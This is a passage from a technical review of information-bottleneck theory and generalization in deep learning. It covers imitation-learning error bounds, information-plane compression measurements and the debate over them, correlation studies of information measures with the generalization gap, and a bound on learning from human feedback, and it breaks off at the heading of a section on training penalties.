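The guarantee without H suits tasks where actions come from a list, such as moves in a game. Its proof requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly with high probability, which a robot that outputs a joint angle will almost never do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is a real limitation, not just a gap in the proof. It constructs tasks in which a smooth, deterministic policy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

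In these tasks, small disturbances die out by themselves, both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. The proof uses two possible physical systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert stabilizes its own system but destabilizes the other. A policy that copies the expert well must therefore destabilize one of the systems, while a policy that does nothing would be stable in both but copy the expert badly. This holds for any learning algorithm that produces policies of this kind from demonstrations alone, so a better bound on the generalization gap would not help.

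These are worst cases, and the simulated walker of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around the result, including action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations whose trajectories spread widely enough through the space of possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The second remedy varies the situations the expert gets into, so it does not support Wang's call for more varied actions in the same situation.

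### New tasks

People usually want a robot policy to handle objects and instructions that the demonstrations did not include. Wang defines the gap over all the situations in which the robot will work and treats the demonstrations as a sample of those situations. If the demonstrations all come from one laboratory, they are not such a sample, and neither theorem applies to a robot working in a home.

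The bounds extend to new tasks if the tasks are assumed to be drawn at random from a population, but n is then the number of tasks. With 10 tasks and 100 demonstrations of each, n is 10 rather than 1,000, and the leading term for 10 bits is 0.83. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) gives a guarantee that averages over a distribution of tasks and depends on how much the demonstrator knows about each task.

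For policies trained from reward, *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) considers an agent that trains on several tasks and then faces new ones without further training. A stochastic encoder compresses each observation into Z. The paper defines excess information as the information in Z that does not help predict the policy, and proves that excess information bounds the generalization error. Excess information resembles superfluous information, with the policy's action in place of Y. The policy's action is thus one possible target when nobody has recorded the correct actions.

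Low excess information cannot guarantee success on every new task. An encoder that keeps only which side the object is on has no excess information for the reaching robot. If the new task is to reach away from the object, a policy that still reaches towards it fails every time. If the new task depends on the background, the encoder has discarded what the robot needs. Any useful guarantee must therefore assume that the old and new tasks are related.

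The paper includes two measures of how related the two tasks are. The first, which needs no encoder, compares the tasks' action distributions and also uses a bisimulation distance, which is small when the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. The second, latent-action divergence, compares the distributions of actions given Z, so it measures whether the encoder has preserved the behaviour that should transfer.

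### A bottleneck in human feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies similar mathematics to language models that learn from human feedback, but the limited channel is the person giving the feedback. What the person wants first becomes a judgment and then a visible response, such as a rating, and each stage can lose information. Let C be the most bits that one response can carry, on average, about what the person wants. If there are M equally likely things the person might want, and any answer suited to one of them is wrong for the others, then

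error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and 2 bits per response, the error rate is at least 70%. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples m, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot reduce the error below it. The conclusion depends on the model receiving only one response about each thing a person wants. Five independent responses about the same thing could carry up to 10 bits, and the lower bound would then fall to zero.

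Cao also gives an upper bound on the gap:

gap ≤ √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Here KL measures how far the distribution of the weights after training is from one chosen before seeing the data. Cao bounds its average by a sum that includes m · C, with C in nats. Dividing by 2m leaves C/2, which does not shrink as data accumulate. After taking the square root, this term alone makes the bound at least 0.83 at 2 bits per response, and above 2.9 bits the bound is vacuous. The true KL may be much smaller, but we can't tell that from the channel capacity.

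Narrowing a layer may help, because the layer can discard background detail and keep everything relevant to the output. A smaller feedback channel capacity C, however, raises the lowest possible error rate, because C measures only information about what the person wants. Compressing the model's representations cannot recover information that the feedback never contained.

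## Measurements of compression during training

The bounds do not show whether ordinary training compresses representations. Since 2017, researchers have tried to find out by estimating the information in each layer during training. Their results conflict, largely because the true I(X;Z) of an ordinary deterministic network is infinite or constant, and different methods of getting a finite, changing value produce different estimates.

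### The information plane

The information plane is a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is one point on it, and measuring the layer after every epoch (one pass through the training data) traces a path. The path goes up when the layer gains information about the correct output and left when it loses information about the input. For the robot with sixteen scenes, the encoder that keeps everything is at (4, 1) and the one that keeps only the side is at (1, 1), so dropping the background moves the point three bits to the left.

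Tishby and Zaslavsky had proposed describing each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these two quantities for small networks. The input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, and a fixed rule gave each pattern a label of 0 or 1 with very little randomness. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To get finite values for the mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into, and counted the results over all 4,096 patterns.

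Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks on 85% of the patterns, each from different random starting weights. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining thousands of epochs, their information about the input slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this decline to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each change to the weights from a small batch of examples. Once the training error is low, the variation in these changes between batches is larger than the average change, so the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this random movement removes unneeded information about the input, and that the resulting compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

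Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots show an exception in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 205 examples, where the compression phase considerably reduced the layers' information about the label. They attributed the overfitting in this case largely to compression.

### Units that saturate

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the 2017 code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common choice in practice, the compression phase disappeared. The estimate of I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, although these networks did well on new data. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU with a different estimator.

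A single unit can explain the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. Suppose a unit multiplies a standard normal input by a weight before applying tanh, and its output is sorted into 30 bins. With a weight of 0.1, the outputs cluster near zero and the binned output carries about 2.6 bits. With a weight of 1, the outputs spread over all the bins and the estimate rises to 4.9 bits. With a weight of 10, 87% of the outputs fall in the two end bins and the estimate drops to 2.0 bits. It approaches 1 bit as the weight grows further. The exact output still determines the input at each of these weights, so the estimate for a network whose weights grow from small to large during training will rise and then fall even though no information is lost. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the rest spread over more and more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

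The bins are also not part of the network, since the next layer receives the exact values. Adding imaginary noise instead of using bins has the same drawback. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function but have different amounts of information by this measure. For example, doubling the weight into a linear unit and halving the weight out of it leaves every output unchanged. If the input and the imaginary noise both have a variance of 1 and the first weight was 1, this change raises the estimate from 0.5 to 1.2 bits. In an updated version of the paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) concluded that paths in the information plane largely reflect the assumptions used to get a finite value, and that more accurate estimation would not fix this.

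### Generalization without compression

Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks, whose units only multiply and add, on examples that another linear network generated, because this setup let them calculate the error on new data exactly. The expected error is the squared distance between the two networks' overall weights, plus a constant for noise in the examples. The information also has an exact formula if one assumes some noise in the hidden layer. The trained network did not compress in either of two settings, one where it generalized well and one where it overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the 4,096 patterns did compress, but they still overfitted modestly.

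Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression, randomness in the weight updates. When they removed this randomness by calculating every update from the whole training set, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random updates create uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with, but this does not necessarily reduce I(X;Z), which depends on how inputs are spread over the values of Z in a single trained network.

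One of their experiments partly supports the bottleneck theory. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the answer. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no compression. The network discarded irrelevant information while it was still learning the relevant part, and a plot of I(X;Z) alone would not have shown this. The missed compression is the part that matters for the theory, because the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues depends on I(X;Z|Y).

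A path in the information plane can show whether a particular estimate falls during a particular training run, but not whether the fall makes the network generalize, because the weights, the training loss and much else change over the same epochs. The counterexamples show that compression, measured in these ways, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, though it might still help some networks.

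### Adaptive bins and exact counts

In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv answers the critics by citing later reports of compression in networks with ReLU and linear units. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reported such evidence. For ReLU networks, Saxe and colleagues had set the bins by the largest activation at any point in training. Activity that starts small then falls into only a few bins, which makes the mutual information estimate more likely to rise during training. Chelombiev and colleagues instead adapted their estimators to the activity at each stage of training.

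With adaptive bins, some networks with non-saturating units also compressed. The amount of compression varied between activation functions, and varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A penalty on large weights increased compression and reduced overfitting, but only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. Adaptive bins remove an artefact of scale, but the estimate still doesn't measure what the next layer receives, which is the exact values.

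Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*, measured I(X;Z) without imposing bins on the activations. They studied networks that compute with low precision, so each unit has a limited set of possible values and I(X;Z) is finite. Tanh networks compressed only in the last hidden layer, and ReLU networks did not compress in any hidden layer. In larger networks, even low precision allowed so many combinations of values that no information was lost.

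### Noise and clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the information finite by adding noise to the output of every hidden unit, so that later layers actually lose whatever the noise hides. A little noise barely changes the network's behaviour. On MNIST, the number of errors stayed at about 50 for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

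"Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks" also uses a single tanh unit to explain compression. The unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and has to separate 3 from the others. While all four outputs can be told apart despite the noise, the unit carries 2 bits about its input. As its weight grows, the outputs for −3 and −1 both approach −1 and become indistinguishable, which reduces the information to 1.5 bits. When the output for 1 joins them, it falls to about 0.8 bits. In a noisy network, I(X;Z) depends on how many clusters of outputs can be told apart, and it falls when the outputs for inputs of the same class move closer together.

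Information about the input also fell in a noisy tanh network on the 12-digit task, as the points for each class gathered in opposite corners of the layer's range. The test loss began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty that discourages saturation, which removed the compression apart from small fluctuations early on. The test loss no longer rose, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. Changing the training to remove compression is closer to an experiment than watching a single run, but the penalty also changes other properties of the weights, and the comparison involves one small task.

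With more noise, the clusters still formed but the information barely fell, because inputs of the same class were hard to tell apart from the start.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had been measuring clustering. In noisy networks, the entropy of the binned outputs rose and fell with the true mutual information. In the original network without noise, the binned estimate depends on the bin size, and with small enough bins it stays near 12 bits, the full entropy of the input. In a convolutional network for MNIST, even with only two bins per unit, nearly every one of the 10,000 images had its own pattern in every layer, so the estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training. In the later layers, however, distances between images of the same class shrank relative to distances between classes, and the entropy of most individual units in one of those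 layers fell. The estimate for a whole layer can therefore stay flat while the layer clusters.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed this literature and came to a similar view. He found evidence both for and against a link between compression and generalization, and judged that the compression in published plots is often geometric, meaning that points move closer together without necessarily losing information. He also warned that estimates can break rules that true mutual information obeys. For example, a later layer can never contain more information about the input than an earlier one, but if all of a layer's values fall into one bin and the next layer multiplies them by 100, the estimate goes up.

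*Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) added to the disagreement by reporting no compression phase in convolutional networks, even with tanh. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues tried to extend the noisy-network method of Goldfeld and colleagues to these larger models. That method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of units. For the small 12-digit network, Goldfeld's group would have needed 4 billion samples under their theorem to keep the error near 10% of the plotted range, but they used 4 million. Butakov and colleagues reduce the values to fewer dimensions before estimating the information between them. They applied this to a convolutional network of nearly realistic size and found features in its path that earlier work had not described.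 Reducing the dimensions can only lose information, so the result is trustworthy only if the reduced versions keep what the two variables share.

Invertible networks avoid the estimation problem because one can reconstruct the input from the representation, so their true I(X;Z) cannot fall during training. Some of them still perform as well as the best ordinary networks. *How not to train your neural network*, the description of a talk listed by Graz University of Technology, cites this as evidence against the theory.

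### The Generalized Information Bottleneck

A newer proposal keeps the two phases by changing the quantity on the horizontal axis. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, start from synergy, the information that features give jointly but not separately. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. For N input features, Westphal and colleagues define

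synergy = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y) ]

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. The two coins have a synergy of 1 bit. Two features that are both copies of Y have a synergy of −1 bit, because each repeats the other.

The vertical axis of their information plane is the information between the network's output and the label. The horizontal axis is

(1/2N) Σ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ]

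where Q is the output, reweighted to emphasise cases in which it matches the label more often than chance would produce. This quantity falls when single features, and sets with one feature missing, give less information about Q.

Westphal and colleagues repeated the small-network experiments with tanh, ReLU and three relatives of ReLU (leaky ReLU, softplus and swish). The usual binned estimate fell only with tanh, while the new quantity fell with all five. It also fell in image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, where the usual estimate showed little or no compression. When they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort news articles by topic, the paths varied widely. The paths became more regular after three epochs of training on random labels, intended to erase biases from pretraining.

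However, a fall in the new quantity does not imply a fall in I(X;Z), and the formula includes no hidden layer. In the two-coin example without the reweighting, a network that just repeats the first coin scores 0.5 bits on the horizontal axis, and one that has learned the correct rule scores 0. The output carries 1 bit about the coins in both cases. The new plane would therefore show compression when a network has only switched from relying on one coin to combining both.

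The final value of the horizontal coordinate also cannot distinguish learning from memorising. Westphal and colleagues treat Q as equal to Y for a network with perfect training accuracy. The coordinate then depends only on the data, so its value on the training set is the same whether the network has learned the rule or memorised the answers. They prove that, under this assumption, their objective is never smaller than the original one, but this does not imply that the two rise and fall together.

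The measurements also have some of the same weaknesses as earlier ones. The main results still rely on binning, and both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a small fall and a large one can look alike. For CIFAR-10, Westphal and colleagues reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to 50 before making any estimates.

### Binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, returned to the original quantity in a setting where it can be estimated well. The hidden units they measured output only 0 or 1, so a layer of ten units has at most 1,024 possible patterns, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the pattern. The sample must still be large enough, because an entropy calculated from N examples can never exceed log₂ N. In their tests with 1,000 examples, the estimates were too low for layers of about seven or more units. They put the maximum layer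 size at about ten units for the 10,000 test images of MNIST.

Several earlier studies were far outside such limits. One used 60,000 images to measure layers of 20 binary units, each with about a million possible patterns. For a layer of eight units with 8-bit precision, as in the networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate could take about 10³⁵ examples. Their objection is about estimating from samples, so it doesn't apply to a task like the 12-digit one if the measurement uses every possible input.

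Researchers trained 375 networks on four datasets for 3,000 epochs each. They measured compression as the percentage drop in a layer's estimated mutual information with the input, from its peak during training to its average over the last 50 epochs. Most experiments showed a drop of at least 25%. In one MNIST network, the estimate for the last hidden layer ended only slightly above 3.3 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely classes, which suggests that the layer had settled on roughly one pattern per digit.

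The timing of compression did not always fit the two-phase account. In the plotted examples with binary units, the estimate of the hidden layer's information about the input was highest at the first epoch, probably because random starting weights produce random binary patterns. In networks with continuous units, small starting weights put most values into a few bins, so the estimate starts low. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 compressed early and gained most of its information about the label afterwards. Networks that compressed more were more accurate in some architectures and less accurate in others.

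### Language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) follows OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. A language model predicts the next token from the text before it. Estimating information about whole passages is infeasible because most passages occur only once, so the paper takes X to be the current token, or a run of up to four tokens, and Y to be the token or tokens that follow.

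Their estimator uses random directions instead of bins. It scales each representation to length 1 and divides it among a set of randomly chosen directions, giving the closest directions the largest shares. Averaging these shares over many representations gives a distribution. They calculate its entropy with and without knowledge of the token, then average the difference over layers to estimate I(X;Z). They used the same 10,000 samples of web text for every model and consider the results useful for comparisons, but not true entropies.

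In the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the following tokens rose first. Information about the input then fell slowly for most of training, starting at about the time the loss levelled off. When the input was a single token, the models compressed it without losing information about the following tokens. When the input was a run of three or four tokens, information about both the input and the following tokens fell. The 1-billion-parameter model showed the initial rise but no lasting compression.

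These are the two phases reported in 2017, this time in far larger networks, but the measurement covers only information about the current token, not I(X;Z) for the whole input. The model computes each representation from all the text so far, so information about the current token could fall while the representation keeps everything about the passage, for instance if the surrounding words come to influence it more. Conklin and colleagues also call a model optimally compressed when I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z), though they acknowledge that this bound is generally looser than the true bottleneck limit.

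This evidence doesn't show that compression causes the larger models' better predictions, because those models also have at least seven times as many parameters as the smallest one. Separating the effect of compression from that of size would require comparing models of the same size, trained on the same text, that differ in how much they compress.

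## Correlations across many trained networks

A single training run can show whether a network compresses, but not whether networks that compress more also generalize better. To study this, researchers train many networks with different settings, calculate a candidate measure for each, and check how well it predicts the generalization gap.

### The design and a forerunner

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well about 40 complexity measures correlated with the generalization gap. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying seven settings such as depth, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They stopped training each network when it reached a set training loss. Otherwise, a measure can do well just by reflecting how far training has progressed, because a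 network that has learned nothing has a gap of about zero.

Studies of this kind report correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the networks' values of the measure, plotted against the generalization gap, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's use only the rank order of the networks, so they are 1 if the measure always rises with the gap, even along a curve.

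Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of I(X;Z) in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, which examined the bound that Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby had conjectured. They used infinitely wide networks, idealised models whose outputs follow a known bell curve, so that they could calculate upper and lower limits on I(X;Z). Each network learned to separate two classes of images from 250 to 2,000 examples. The conjectured bound should hold at least 95% of the time. It always held on MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and it held for 93.6% of results on EuroSAT (satellite images), but for only 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.5% on SVHN. It did better for accurate networks. For one of the best on CIFAR-10, the generalization gap was 5.6 percentage points and the bound was 7.6.

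The bound predicted the generalization gap only modestly. Among networks with no training errors, Kendall's coefficient between the two ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 across the five datasets. In an experiment on all 45 pairs of classes in each dataset, where training accuracy varied, training accuracy alone had a higher median rank correlation with the gap than the bound did.

### Small networks with constrained information

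Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the sum in their theorem for trained encoders, I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S), predicts the generalization gap better than either term alone. They first trained small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes from 50 examples. The encoders were stochastic, and training held an estimate of I(X;Z) near 1.5, about half the value it reached without the constraint. They dropped 36 of the 216 runs because their training accuracy was below 85%.

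The Pearson correlation with the gap in loss was 0.38 for I(X;Z|Y), 0.02 for the encoder information and 0.41 for the sum. The sum's lead of 0.03 over I(X;Z|Y) is small. The 216 runs cover 108 combinations of training settings, each with two sample sizes for estimating the information. The reported correlations use the larger sample, so they probably come from about 90 networks. With that many networks, chance alone can shift a correlation of 0.4 by about 0.09.

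The lead also depends on a rescaling. The raw estimates of encoder information were so much larger than those of I(X;Z|Y) that they dominated the sum, which had a correlation of only 0.02. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore multiplied the encoder information by a constant that made its average equal to that of I(X;Z|Y). They justify this by the difference between the two estimators, but their theorem gives both quantities the same weight.

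I(X;Z) itself had a correlation of 0.37, although training was supposed to hold it constant. Training controlled an estimate calculated from the 50 training points, while the correlation used one from 500 fresh points.

In a further 144 networks, trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST without the constraint, the best version of the sum again had the highest Pearson correlations, 0.76 on MNIST and 0.65 on FashionMNIST. The best measures of representation alone reached 0.55 and 0.51. However, the best version of the sum was the plain one on MNIST and the rescaled one on FashionMNIST.

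### 540 image classifiers

The main experiment used residual networks of 56, 83 and 110 layers, each trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. These networks were deterministic, so Kawaguchi and colleagues added imaginary noise to the representations to get finite estimates. The correlations with the gap in loss were:

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
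| I(X;Z\|Y), smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Sum, smallest over layers | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Training loss | −0.84 | −0.81 |

The ranges come from two ways of treating the random seed. The sum has a much higher Pearson correlation than the other information measures, but its advantage nearly disappears with rank correlation, because the layer average of I(X;Z) does about as well without any encoder information.

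Training loss predicts the gap about as well as the sum does, but its correlation has the opposite sign. Training error predicts the gap in error rates better than the best sum does, with Pearson correlations of −0.88 and 0.76 respectively. The networks' training accuracies ranged from 54% to 100%, so the experiment lacked the control that Jiang and colleagues used. The information measures may therefore partly reflect how well each network fitted its training set.

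The correlation between the error gap and the test error was −0.61, so networks with larger gaps tended to make fewer mistakes on new images. Someone who used the sum to pick the network with the smallest predicted gap would probably have picked one of the less accurate networks.

### What the estimates measured

Kawaguchi and colleagues used an upper bound on mutual information that averages logarithms of probabilities. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the bound equals the average squared distance between the representations of two images, divided by 2σ². For I(X;Z|Y), both images come from the same class, so the estimate measures how widely each class is spread relative to the imaginary noise, and it has no upper limit. For one network it was about 57,800 at the input and 5,300 at the last hidden layer, whereas identifying which of 15,000 images the network received takes at most 13.9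 bits.

They estimated the encoder information with SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights as they vary late in training, and compared the curves for five training sets. This comparison gave an upper bound of about 3,700 for the first convolutional layer and 5.8 million for all the layers up to the last hidden one, whereas a direct calculation with five training sets could give at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The upper bounds can still rank networks, but they can't be used as numbers of bits in the theorem.

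Their relative sizes also determine which layer has the smallest sum. I(X;Z|Y) alone is smallest at the last hidden layer, while in the same network the sum is smallest just after the first convolution, where I(X;Z|Y) makes up 83% of it. The table's figures of 0.71 and 0.84 may therefore describe different layers, and adding the encoder information may help mainly by moving the measurement to an earlier layer.

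The correlations also depend on how the noise is chosen. For the results in the table, Kawaguchi and colleagues chose the noise level that best fitted each layer's activations, while requiring that the estimated information not rise with depth. At the input, Z is the image itself, so the true information is the same for every network trained on the same images. Yet the estimate of I(X;Z) at the input had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the gap. This correlation almost certainly comes from the noise level, which the requirement ties to the later layers. When Kawaguchi and colleagues instead scaled the noise to each layer's largest activation, the correlation at the input fell to about zero.

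With that second choice of noise, the sum also no longer had a higher Pearson coefficient than the smallest I(X;Z) over the layers. The best sum reached 0.84, against 0.85 for the smallest I(X;Z). The sum's Spearman coefficient was still slightly higher, at 0.82 against 0.80.

### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues avoid these estimates by measuring how many bits it takes to encode the training labels using a network's predictions as it learns. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the training images, but only Alice has the labels, and she sends them to Bob in blocks. If there are ten classes, each label in the first block takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Alice and Bob then train identical networks on that block, with the same random seed, and use the predictions to encode the second block. A label to which the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. They train again on both blocks,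 encode the third, and so on.

The total is the prequential code length. The prequential regret is this total minus the number of bits needed to encode all the labels with the final network, which has already trained on them. If 1,000 labels are coin tosses and the network gives even odds for each new image, the total is 1,000 bits. A final network that has memorised the labels needs zero bits to encode them, so the regret is 1,000 bits. If the labels follow a simple rule that the network learns from the first 50, the regret is about 50 bits.

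After the last block, Bob can train on all the labels and obtain exactly Alice's network. Her message must therefore contain whatever the weights took from the labels, although she never sent any weights. Yang and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality. Let θ be the final weights and let X and Y stand for all the training inputs and labels. Then

average regret ≥ I(θ;Y|X) + KL

where KL is the average number of extra bits that the block-by-block predictions cost compared with the true label probabilities. If training is deterministic, I(θ;Y|X) equals H(θ|X), the average length of the best code for the weights when both sides know the images.

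The proof starts by writing the regret as the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the final network gives to the training labels, and the denominator is the probability that the block-by-block predictions gave them. The proof then replaces the numerator with the probability that someone who knew the images and the final weights would assign to the labels. Bayes's rule rewrites that probability in terms of how much the labels reveal about the weights.

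The replacement is valid only if the final network gives the labels at least that much probability. Yang and colleagues call this the interpolation-genericity condition. They expect it to hold when a network nearly fits its training set and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. It can fail if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that its weights identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a large network, because that would require knowing which weights training would produce from every possible set of labels.

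### From regret to encoder information

A separate argument connects description length to the bottleneck:

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average description length of θ

If the weights have a short description, the encoder information in the theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues is also small. This information is a mutual information, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the encoder. Because the weights determine the encoder, the encoder's entropy is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most the average length of any code for them.

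A small regret does not guarantee a small I(φ;S), because the chain requires a bound on H(θ) and the regret gives a bound only on H(θ|X). H(θ|X) excludes any information the weights contain about the training inputs. For example, the encoder that memorises 1,000 random labels has a regret of 1,000 bits, but its encoder information is about 11,200 bits when there are a billion possible inputs.

I(θ;Y|X) also cannot exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the labels when the images are known. If each image has only one possible label, both quantities are zero, however much the network stores. CIFAR-10 is close to that case, so nearly all of the regret there must come from the KL term, which reflects how badly the network predicted labels it had not yet seen.

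### A bound that is always vacuous

Yang and colleagues also derive a generalization bound from the regret. They draw m + n examples, split them at random into m for training and n for testing, and bound the number of test errors. Their proof uses a code that first specifies the split and then the weights. With 15,000 training and 10,000 test examples, specifying the split alone takes about 24,300 bits.

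That cost makes the bound useless. Let C be the number of possible splits and suppose the network makes no training errors. The bound allows b test errors if a random split would put all b of them in the test set with a probability of at least

(δ / 2C) · 2^(−2 · average regret / δ)

For b = n, that probability is 1/C, which is larger than this threshold even when the regret is zero. The bound is therefore always consistent with the network being wrong on every test example, including when there are training errors. A second version of the bound, for training with randomness, also includes the penalty for the split and is equally vacuous.

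### How well the regret predicts the gap

The evidence for the regret is therefore its correlations. Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 grid of Kawaguchi and colleagues, dividing the training set into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with both the loss gap and the error gap.

The comparison with the earlier figures of 0.84 to 0.85 is loose. Yang and colleagues copied those correlations from the earlier paper but trained new networks for the regret, with ten times the initial learning rate. They also excluded networks with a training accuracy below 85%, while the earlier set included much weaker ones.

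A high correlation is also partly due to how the regret and the gap are defined. The regret per example is the average loss on blocks the network has not trained on yet, minus the final training loss. The gap is the loss on test images minus the same training loss. With 40 blocks, the last one holds about 13% of the training set, and a network trained on the other 87% predicts its labels. This is much like an ordinary validation test, but Yang and colleagues do not compare the regret with one. The regret needs no extra data, but computing it takes up to 40 rounds of training.

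Across 99 networks of 18 to 152 layers trained on CIFAR-100, the correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. Three outliers had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. Strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%, so they violated the interpolation condition.

### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Jiang and colleagues warn that a training setting can change both the measure and the gap, so the two can be correlated across networks even if the measure has no effect on the gap. Strong weight decay, for example, can reduce the gap by stopping a network from fitting its training set. It can also shrink the network's activations, which may reduce the estimated information.

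This problem could affect the CIFAR-10 grid. Its 540 networks come from only 27 combinations of depth, weight decay and batch size, each repeated with five training sets and four seeds. Kawaguchi and colleagues observed that the networks clustered by performance, and they attributed the clusters mostly to batch size and weight decay. Much of the correlation could therefore come from differences between the clusters.

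One remedy is to compare networks that differ in only one setting, then average the results over all settings. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth but is otherwise random. Its Kendall correlation with the generalization gap is 0.36 over all their networks and 0.11 after this correction. Neither Kawaguchi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report corrected figures.

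A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail completely in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 measures, including weight norms, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For every measure, they found some change of settings under which it always predicted the wrong direction for the generalization gap. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found similar instability in the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through a network. With small training sets, changing only the learning rate raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, with little effect on test error.

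*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) evaluated image classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that how well a generalization measure worked depended strongly on the test conditions. A measure that works on ordinary test images may therefore fail for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

A measure can also stop predicting the gap once training penalizes it. In another set of small networks, Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated I(X;Z) by sorting activations into bins. The estimate's Pearson correlation with the gap was 0.30 after ordinary training and −0.04 after training with a bottleneck penalty.

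A measure can even fall without any change in what the network does. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with a bound that depends on the size of its weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the bound but leaves every classification the same. Estimates of I(X;Z|Y) have a similar weakness if the imaginary noise is fixed, because rescaling a layer changes them, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. In both cases the generalization gap stays the same. Testing whether real compression would help a given network requires varying it during training and comparing the results.

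## Experiments that compress classifiers

Researchers test whether compression helps by adding an information penalty to the training loss and comparing the resulting networks with networks trained without it. Most of these experiments report test accuracy, and only a few report the generalization gap. The penalties usually come with added noise and can change the shape of the decision boundary, so better results alone do not show that compression was the cause.

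### Adding a penalty to the training loss

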